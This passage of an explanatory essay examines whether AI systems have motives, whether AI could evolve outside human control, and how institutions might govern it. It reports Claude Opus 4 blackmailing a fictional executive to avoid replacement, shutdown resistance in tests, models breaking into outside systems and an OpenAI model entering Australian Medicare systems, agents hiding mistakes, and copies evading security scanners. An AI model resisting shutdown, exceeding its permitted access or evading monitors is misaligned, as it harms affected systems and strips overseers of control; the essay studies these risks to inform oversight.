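In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, defends describing models as having goals, saying that people at AI companies talk about models' motivations "because it's useful and predictive". Similarly, chess players say that a program wants to trade queens because this helps them guess its next move, though they know it has no feelings about queens. Boudry objects that the group assumes a unified agent with coherent drives.

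In a third interpretation, a system that has learned not to give up may treat a safety rule as one more obstacle, without acting out a story or pursuing its own interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains OpenAI's July case similarly. He says the company trained the model to keep working without giving up, and the model applied this even at the limits of its sandbox. Instrumental convergence predicts much the same behavior, with the assigned task as the goal. This interpretation seems to best fit the cybersecurity incidents, in which the models acted recklessly but always for the sake of the exercise.

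### What would tell them apart

In a comment on Human Progress's newsletter, an essayist on AI proposed a useful standard: a model with a motive should defend an objective over time and across contexts. By this standard, a real survival motive should appear whatever the task, and even when there is no task left. Models that resist shutdown in one set-up comply in another when the wording changes, and the essayist sees no evidence of a model that meets the standard.

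One could test for a drive to survive by giving an agent dull work, letting it finish, and then announcing a routine shutdown, with no affair, villain or deadline. An agent that resists shutdown only to complete its task would have no reason to object once the task was done, and a model continuing a story would have no drama to continue. If the agent still resisted, and did so under different names, wordings and employers, that would be much better evidence of a drive to survive than anything in the office scenario. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent gave up some success at its work to keep running.

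Researchers could separate the other two explanations by keeping the facts the same and changing the style, for example by replacing the emails about Kyle with a dry list. If the model is following a story, its behaviour should change. If it is merely persistent, the style should matter little, and misconduct should depend on whether it can finish the task honestly and whether its training rewarded stopping.

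The existing results support more than one explanation. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to protect, which is consistent with blackmail being a way to complete its assigned work. Claude Opus 4 mostly continued, even though its replacement would have carried on the same work, which looks more like self-preservation or the repetition of a very familiar story. The later success of retraining on better stories favours the second of these explanations, but it doesn't rule out a weak drive for self-preservation that the retraining removed.

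Describing models as having goals could be useful whichever explanation is right, so it needs a different test. Researchers could measure a model's preferences with questions like those in *Utility Engineering* and use them to predict what the model does in long, unrelated jobs. If these predictions were more accurate than ones based only on the wording of each job, it would make sense to say that the model has motives of its own. So far, the most persistent aims in the cybersecurity incidents lasted for a single run of 10 to 34 hours, and all of them came from the exercise.

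## Whether AI could begin to evolve outside human control, 1991 to 2026

The aims in those incidents ended with the exercise, so they weren't passed from one agent to the next. But evolution can happen without aims. If programs copy themselves, the copies differ, and some kinds multiply faster than others, the population will change in directions nobody chose. The best-known demonstration began with a single program of 80 instructions.

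### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). It had room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program that only copied itself, which he had originally written to debug the simulator. The program and its copies took turns running, and random errors altered their code. Once memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly those that were old or had made many errors. No program could overwrite another, but any program could read and run its neighbours' code.

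Nobody designed what came next. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives the lengths of typical programs, which appeared in roughly this order:

| Type | Instructions | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a neighbour's code to copy itself |
| Resistant host | 79 | Stopped these parasites from spreading |
| New parasite | 51 | Got round the resistance |
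| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Made parasites copy it instead of themselves |
| Social type | 61 | Reproduced only next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Slipped in between social programs and exploited them |

The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers that Ray used.

A single flipped bit could produce the parasite. The ancestor found its beginning and end by searching for short markers in its code. The error turned the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of a nearby host. Because they had about half as much code to copy, they could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts (Ray, 1996, *parasites*).

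The hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to produce more hyper-parasites. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had "no idea" Tierra would produce all these types.

Ray had designed Tierra to make evolution easy, though. In ordinary computer code, almost any random change breaks the program, so he created a language in which more changes would be harmless or useful. He thought real computer viruses were unlikely ever to evolve, but he still kept Tierra on a simulated computer because programs that did evolve on real ones might be very hard to get rid of.

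Tierra therefore shows that exploitation can arise quickly where programs can copy themselves freely and code tolerates errors, but ordinary software may not meet those conditions. Language models may weaken that reassurance, because a model that can program doesn't have to change code at random, and many of its changes will work.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry think AI may be getting closer to evolving on its own. Their paper "Evolvable AI" appeared in the journal PNAS in April 2026. According to its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, AI becomes evolvable when its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

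The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control which systems reproduce, much as in domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and selection favours whatever spreads there. Tierra was an ecosystem, but it ran in a closed environment.

Engineers have been breeding software since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the best. Researchers now do something similar with prompts and whole models.

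Müller and colleagues expect evolution in AI to be much faster than in animals, partly because AI can inherit what earlier systems learned. An exact copy of a trained model has everything the original learned in training, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he developed at work. Designers, or the system itself, can also make a useful change on purpose instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. A language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

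Müller and colleagues think that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before" it reaches human-level intelligence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the passage. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, gives rabies as an example. The virus has no brain, but it can make a far more intelligent mammal aggressive, and the mammal's bite then passes the virus on in saliva. This ability evolved because variants that had it spread more.

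They also argue that a self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to live. That is possible, but "sooner or later" could mean a very long time. Ordinary computer viruses have used people's machines and electricity for decades without leaving anyone short of either.

### Milk and intelligence

Müller and colleagues think cattle breeding is a misleading precedent for controlling AI. People have bred cattle for thousands of years without cows becoming harder to manage, but, they argue, breeders selected for traits such as milk yield that have little to do with whether people can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control over other species depends on our having more of it than they do.

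Boudry, the philosopher who defended the comparison with domestication, answers that becoming more capable doesn't make an AI want to escape human control. Chess programs have improved for decades and now beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than before.

Chess is a convenient example for him because skill at chess is useless for anything else. But a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software could use that skill to get out of a closed environment. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests did so without any apparent wish to be free. Models with this skill would therefore need stronger containment even if they had no desire to escape.

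Cattle breeders selected for temperament as well as milk, and AI developers select for good behaviour as well as ability. Whether AI begins to evolve outside human control depends on whether selection for obedience keeps up with selection for ability.

### Why imperfect control selects for escape

According to Müller and colleagues, any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for ways around it, unless the control is perfect. Antibiotics, for example, kill susceptible bacteria and leave more room for resistant ones.

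A scanner that removes more copies of a self-copying program also gives a much greater advantage to any copies that can evade it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has spread to a million computers, and that ten of the copies happen to be invisible to security software. If each scan deletes 99% of the visible copies, and we ignore new copying between scans, three scans leave about one visible copy and all ten invisible ones. If the survivors then double every day, there will be a million again in 17 days, and the same scanner will be almost useless. A scanner that deleted only half of the visible copies each time would need 17 scans before the invisible ones were in the majority.

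Imperfect tools can be enough if defenders act while the population is small. If they had started when there were 1,000 copies, the chance that even one was invisible would have been about 1%, and a few scans would probably have removed them all. People eradicated smallpox with imperfect vaccination, although Boudry points out that it is the only infectious disease they have managed to eradicate.

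### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues say that some research is "edging closer" to AI that evolves without human control. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, then tests the new agent and keeps it if it works and does something interesting. Because the agents are programmers that modify agents' code, an improvement can also make later improvements easier.

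Boudry considers this plain breeding. None of the agents reproduces in the wild, and people chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. An agent that does badly on them is unlikely to have descendants, however good it might be at surviving elsewhere.

Ray's distinction between two kinds of artificial evolution supports him. In Tierra, the programs contained the instructions for copying themselves, and nobody specified what counted as success. Ray contrasted this with simulations in which the simulator copies programs according to fixed criteria, which he thought could never be as creative as natural selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine is of this second kind.

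However, this kind of breeding involves unusually little human supervision. A dog breeder looks at the puppies, but here a program produces each variant and an automatic test judges it. If an agent found a loophole in the test, it would have more descendants. People would still control the test, but until someone noticed the loophole, they would be breeding for something they had not intended.

### Many breeders or none

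Boudry seems to assume that someone is in charge of domestication. Müller and colleagues object that this is often untrue of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Copying and modifying these models costs little money, and companies, hobbyists and criminals all want different things from them. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but an app maker may then select for models that hold people's attention, and a criminal for models that get past filters.

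Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still human selection. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crops without any central plan, and people bred dogs in many directions at once. Because people's tastes differ so much, he argues, AIs are less likely to converge on one selfish type. A criminal who selects a model for theft is dangerous, as is a company that designs an addictive cigarette, but in both cases the harm comes from human intentions.

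Until the Chinese company Moonshot made the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro public in November 2026, it could decide which versions of the model existed. Now anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, retrain it or merge it with another, and Moonshot can't recall the copies if it finds a fault. OpenAI was able to drop GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not released that model's weights.

Someone still has to run and pay for every copy of Kimi, so Boudry is right that this is not an ecosystem scenario. But a breeder who can no longer stop a line from reproducing has lost the most important means of controlling it. The comparison with dogs is also less comforting if the many breeders want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone who runs an AI agent wants it to keep working without supervision, which could push very different systems in the same direction.

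### Judging by behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that even careful breeding can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people won't understand how it works and will have to judge it by its behaviour, but tests can miss rare disasters.

Boudry answers, as he and Friederich had before, that breeders long managed without understanding genes.

The difference may be scale. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail catastrophically about ten times a day. Every copy of the model has the fault, whereas a breeder who overlooks a bad temper in one puppy has only one bad dog. But a developer who finds the fault can correct all the copies at once, provided they are still under the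 developer's control.

### How an arms race might end

Boudry accepts that some AI is likely to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately. He agrees that attempts to destroy it would select for hardier strains. But he doesn't think this would be the end of the world.

He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites and predators also rarely wipe out the species they live on, and people would have obedient AIs to help them hunt the feral ones. He thinks the danger becomes existential only if a rogue AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible.

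Tierra gives this argument mixed support. In some runs, the advantage shifted back and forth between hosts and parasites, as Ray describes in *immunity*. But when hyper-parasites evolved, they drove the parasites to extinction. People would want that outcome, but the old order did not return. Social programs soon replaced the hyper-parasites as the dominant type, and cheats then invaded.

Biology has exceptions too. In a footnote, Boudry mentions that our ancestors helped drive several large animals to extinction. He attributes this to the unusual gap in intelligence and technology between them and the animals, and expects feral AIs to face benign AIs rather than defenceless prey. His argument depends heavily on the benign AIs being about as capable as the feral ones and remaining obedient while fighting them.

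Parasites also tend to spare their hosts, because they can't live without them. As with Bryson's microbes, this comparison is reassuring only while machines depend on people.

One of Boudry's readers offers a different reason for hope, comparing an escaped AI to a stray dog rather than a wolf. Strays are feral, not wild, and they still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI would likewise start with the character its developers had given it. Good manners might survive for a long time, but a tendency to stop when asked would be a serious handicap among AIs that people were trying to delete.

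### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry thought the comparison weakened their case, because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has been under human control for its whole history.

They replied that he had misunderstood. They meant that people knew the routes by which a new disease could emerge before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts even this, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict what kind of feral AI might cause trouble.

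Boudry thinks that a drive for self-preservation or dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless someone programmed it. This is an important point, but it applies less to simple traits, and parasitism can be very simple. In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, or only about ten generations. Programs evolving outside human control might therefore become a nuisance long before they became anything like a rival species.

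Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They acknowledge that this did not result from evolution, but they think it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Copying is only part of what evolution requires. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest looking for five properties in an AI system and its surroundings:

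- It can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Changes to its code, memory or tools persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as an agent that rewrites its own instructions.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as a market or a test.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

In their words, the question should be "Can this system become a lineage?" Several of these properties are already common. Many agents can use a browser, customers choose between them, and some agents improve their own instructions, skills and memory as they work. The exchange in PNAS doesn't establish that any population of AIs has combined all five properties for long without people paying to run it. Even an escaped copy that is good at copying itself will stop running if it can't obtain computing time.

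So Boudry seems to be right that AI is not yet evolving on its own, and Müller and colleagues seem to be right that several of the parts it would need are in place. It is less clear from the evidence how long it would take to put them together. Open release could shorten that time, because once one company publishes a model with the missing parts, many other people can copy and modify it.

### How much caution

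Müller and colleagues think this uncertainty is a reason to act, and appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could bring about the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues say the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

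Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which kept people burning coal and other fuels whose pollution caused tens of thousands of premature deaths. Denmark and several other countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although by his account COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a stricter rule may make sense for irreversible catastrophes.

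The Rio wording is more modest than Müller and colleagues' use of it. It recommends cost-effective measures, which still requires weighing costs against benefits, whereas planning for the worst outcome could justify almost any restriction. The difference matters less for the case that worries them most, the release of self-replicating agents into the wild, because Boudry also wants to ban it. Few people would lose much from such a ban. The harder decisions concern open-weight models and ordinary agents, which are useful to many people but could also become the basis for systems outside human control.

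### Humans and AI as one organism

Szathmáry is known for a theory of major evolutionary transitions he developed with the biologist John Maynard Smith. In several of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells became animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Szathmáry fears a new transition in which AI replaces or dominates us. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that AI might instead become part of us.

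They compare this with the origin of complex cells, in which two kinds of microbe merged. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other to its mitochondria, which supply energy. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. The AI might not have to reproduce. In a passage quoted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg imagine a single system spread throughout society that learns from people and shapes them in turn.

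Natural selection can act on people and AI together only if the combination is heritable. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a simple rule would be enough: every child receives an AI device containing a copy of what was on a parent's device. Families with a helpful combination might then have more children and pass on both the human and AI parts.

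An experiment with bacteria shows that selection on a partnership can overcome the advantage of one partner. Researchers mixed two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and put samples in 60 small wells. Every two days they used half of the mixtures to start two new ones each and discarded the rest. When they chose the mixtures at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to an even split, both strains survived.

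The human version would be slow. If one kind of family had 10% more children than another, it would take about seven generations, or roughly 200 years, to double its relative numbers, whereas AI models now last for months. The inheritance would also be easy to break. A teenager who switched to the assistant her friends used would have replaced her half of the family inheritance, just as people pick up norms from their peers instead of their parents. The researchers could keep bacteria in separate wells, but people would need a strict law or custom to keep each family's assistants separate.

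Companies might begin to evolve sooner. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that businesses vary and compete but don't normally have offspring. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new staff, and the new company would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of system and staff that produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects that people in such companies would be chosen, trained or kept on according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

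Hochberg says that a merger would not necessarily be threatening, because although the parts lost some autonomy in earlier transitions, the results were more complex and stable forms of life. That is less reassuring for humans, who would be among the parts. Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in charge, and that humans could find themselves in the position of mitochondria. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, and almost every animal depends on them, but they have lost most of their genes, and the nucleus controls when they reproduce.

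## Whether institutions can govern such systems, 2017 to 2026

People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and switch off, whereas mitochondria have lost control over their own reproduction. The most practical reply to the worry about machines without human motives is that the people making these decisions mostly work for companies, and governments have long experience of making companies do things they would rather not do. For example, most bridges stay up, and courts can penalize the firms that build them even though a bridge itself has no fear of punishment.

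The reply assumes that some person or firm can change how the system behaves, and that the authorities can find out what it did and who was responsible. It also assumes that the penalty outweighs what the responsible party gains from the misconduct, and that the government wants to use its powers for the public. None of these assumptions concerns what goes on inside the machine. People can usually take them all for granted with bridges.

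### Robots as legal persons

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights and duties, and it needn't be human. Companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River are legal persons.

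The resolution did not create any such status, and in it the Parliament said that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". But the Parliament worried that if a robot learned for itself and nobody could have foreseen what it would do, a victim might have nobody to sue.

Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, summarized the case against electronic persons that she had made with the law professors Tom Grant and Mihailis Diamantis. The case rests on her view that nobody can build into a machine the fears that the law uses to deter people, though a programmer can easily make one print "Don't put me in jail!". Punishing a company works only to the extent that the people who control it suffer.

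An electronic person could still pay damages if somebody gave it money, but its owner could then decide how much it had to lose. Suppose a company has a scheme that would earn €5 million but has a one in ten chance of doing €200 million of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, it can expect to lose €15 million, so it should drop the scheme. If it can hand the scheme to an electronic person with a fund of €1 million, and nobody can sue the company, its expected cost falls to €100,000. It can then expect to make €4.9 million, although the risk of damage is the same.

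Something similar happened in the 1980s to the creditors of the International Tin Council, a body that a group of states ran to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council couldn't pay its debts. The English courts found no way to make those states pay instead.

Deterrence requires a subject that fairly reliably responds to threats by obeying the law. Some language models now behave as though a penalty would matter to them, but their behaviour in tests is a poor basis for punishment. When a fictional executive planned to replace Claude Opus 4, the model responded by blackmailing him in most test runs. Models' behaviour in such tests also changed a great deal with the details of the story.

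Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. The Parliament's less famous suggestions have held up better. It proposed compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for damage that no policy covers. This would compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person, and it would give insurers a reason to find out which systems cause accidents. The Parliament also raised the possibility of strict liability, under which a victim must prove that the robot malfunctioned and that this caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless or why the robot acted as it did.

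### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's main law on the subject, the AI Act, places its duties on the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. It applies in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out as follows:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
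| August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement against model developers |
| December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate |

The duties on model developers matter most here. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, they must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that companies with the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, then assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it poses.

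Since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and have models withdrawn. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A fine of that size may not deter a large company. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company sees a one in four chance of paying it, the expected cost is €150 million, which could be worth paying to get a very profitable model to market first. Losing the whole European market would cost much more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent. But withdrawal does little once people have downloaded a model's parameters, as they have with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

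The AI Office also has to find the violations. It prefers to discuss problems with companies in "technical compliance dialogues" before using its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

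The new ban on deepfakes shows how a law can deal with behaviour that nobody wanted. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a company can't sell a system intended to make such images. It also can't sell a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A regulator could apply the same test to an agent that breaks into computers, without deciding whether the agent had a motive.

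By contrast, another of the July amendments defines an AI component's "safety function" by the purpose its maker gives it. Having such a function can bring a component under the high-risk rules. This definition is simpler for companies but less suited to systems that do things their makers never intended.

### Controls on copying

The AI Act mostly treats a system as a product. Rana and Singh point out that rules about a system's purpose, abilities and security don't show when it has become part of a population of agents that persist, change and compete.

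Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want rules that act directly on the evolution of AI. In the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they propose controlling replication to limit how fast any variant can multiply, treating variants of a model as genetic material so that people attend to what each version passes on, and changing selection pressures so that deceptive systems stop doing well. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control, because they expect anything less to favour systems that can evade it.

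This seems hard to do in practice. Claude Fable 5.2 can direct hundreds of subordinate agents on one job, and starting each of them arguably counts as reproduction. No office could approve every copy, so it would have to approve rules about who may start copies and where, and some people would break them. Nobody has authority over every country, and anyone who did would hold a worrying amount of power. Müller and colleagues themselves mention a trade-off between how useful AI is and how controllable it is, which gives buyers a reason to prefer looser controls.

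Weaker measures could still help. Escaped agents need computing power, for example, so checking who rents it would make it harder for them to sustain a population. Agents that are good at faking an identity would be more likely to survive these checks, but the checks could keep the population small enough for people to find and remove.

Rana and Singh's proposal is closer to something a regulator could use. Their assessment would check an AI system for the five properties that could turn it into a lineage, such as creating new instances of itself and passing on changes.

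An ordinary product could have all five. For example, an agent that manages advertising for an online shop might start helper agents when it is busy, save notes about which advertisements worked, and rewrite its own instructions every night. The owner might run several versions, each with a browser, and keep whichever sells most. The agent would still pose little danger to the shop as long as the owner pays for the computing and can stop it.

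Rana and Singh would attach conditions to the release of agents. An agent could not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a revocable digital signature. Agents would run in sandboxes, and an independent log would record their riskier actions. They would also have to pass shutdown tests fixed in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

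Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records covering instructions, memories, tools, merged models and the systems that supply rewards in training. If a developer discovered that version 12 of an agent had learned to hide its mistakes, the records might show that versions 15 and 19 reused its memory, even though they run on a newer model. The developer would then know to correct those versions too.

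The scheme would be quite useful for companies that want to comply, but it would do little about a criminal who keeps no records. Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much, and they didn't try the scheme on any real agent.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by making the server run its instructions without an account or password. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model had been researching public healthcare costs. The portal was meant to give anyone health statistics, according to the same report, but the government says the parts the model reached were not public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the model reached four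 government systems in all.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported evidence that the model reached patients' records, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) says OpenAI's review found none.

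OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were angry about the delay.

For about the first eight weeks of the 84 days, OpenAI didn't know about the breach. It found out in mid-August, when a separate incident led it to review what its models had done during earlier training and testing. It then took nearly four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia, because it wanted to finish investigating first. It has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

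The Australian government wasn't especially quick either. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal these delays.

A law with a short deadline for reporting breaches might have removed most of the four-week reporting delay, but it couldn't have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI identified the breach. That would have required somebody to check what the model was doing much sooner. Bryson recommended in 2018 that companies log what an AI system perceives and decides, so that there is evidence for holding the people in charge to account. OpenAI evidently had some such records, since it could identify the breach afterwards, and they helped establish responsibility but didn't stop the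 model.

OpenAI was responsible in the ordinary sense, because it built and ran the model, but it is harder to say what offence anyone committed. Criminal liability often depends on intent, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the model to enter the portal. Strict liability does not require intent, but it compensates people for damage, and reading some aggregate statistics does little damage. A regulator that could fine a company for poor supervision would not have to prove intent or damage.

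The breach is therefore stronger evidence against the authorities' ability to find out what AI systems do than against their ability to punish someone afterwards. The delay was embarrassing in a case that involved only one model and a statistics website, but a similar delay could be disastrous with a program that copied itself, since the copies could multiply until it was discovered.

### A six-week delay

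Some of the people building these systems have asked for stricter rules. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

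Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that produced two such models a year would wait four to six months in total. Other work could continue during the wait, because Amodei opposes a general pause.

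The waiting period would slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up the creation of its successor, and give people time to find faults before the next generation inherits them. A 60-day wait might not have been enough in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

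An example with invented numbers shows how six weeks could shrink so much. Suppose work during the delay makes up for three-quarters of the lost time, leaving Anthropic about ten days behind its original schedule. Suppose also that Anthropic had only a one in four chance of being the first to reach the dangerous capabilities. If another company gets there first, Anthropic's delay makes no difference. On average, the world would gain about two and a half days.

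The delay could still serve its stated purpose of making Anthropic's own model safer, but it shows why one company can't do much about the general pace. If a rule applied to every leading company, no rival could use the time to overtake. Such a rule would also suit a company that wants to be careful without losing customers, which may be part of why Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

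David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually to keep out competitors. The worry is fair when a large company proposes the rules for its own industry, because a small rival may struggle to pay for tests and evaluators. That is a reason to let someone else write the details, but it doesn't show that testing and waiting periods wouldn't work.

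Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he agreed that AI's "bad elements" need careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. So the competitive pressure that Hendrycks described between companies also operates between states. The EU can threaten to close its market to a model, but the US government is best placed to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from training one, because they are American companies.

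### Institutions that stop needing people

The American government may change its policy after an election or an accident. Kulveit and colleagues raise the deeper problem that governments might gradually lose their reasons to protect people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. The other requires no effort, because the institutions depend on people's work. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

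Suppose a government raises 60 of every 100 units of tax from people's work, and that spending 10 units on schools would eventually raise this part of its revenue by a quarter, or 15 units. Even a government that cared nothing for children would build the schools. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, and only 6 of every 100 units come from people's work. The same improvement would bring in 1.5 units, so the schools would lose money. The government would still build them if voters insisted, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

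Voters might well insist, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that voters' deliberate influence would weaken at the same time. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI, and companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for rules that make it easier. Existing law already gives employers an extra reason to replace workers, because requirements meant to protect them, such as minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, impose costs that have few equivalents for AI.

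In one outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while more and more of the economy serves purposes that have little to do with them. In a worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable. The researchers don't think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would prevent such outcomes, because the designers face the same competition as everyone else.

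Bryson's partial answer is to tax companies' wealth directly and share the revenue among the countries where their users live. This would help distribute the money but would do less to distribute influence, because people who live on payments depend on whoever decides how large the payments are.

Bryson also says that nothing about AI is "more inevitable than slavery or the hereditary rights of monarchy". People have largely abolished both, even though they benefited those in power, so economic advantage doesn't decide everything. But enslaved people could revolt or escape, and kings needed subjects to fill their armies and pay their taxes. People seeking reform would have less to bargain with if their labor no longer mattered.

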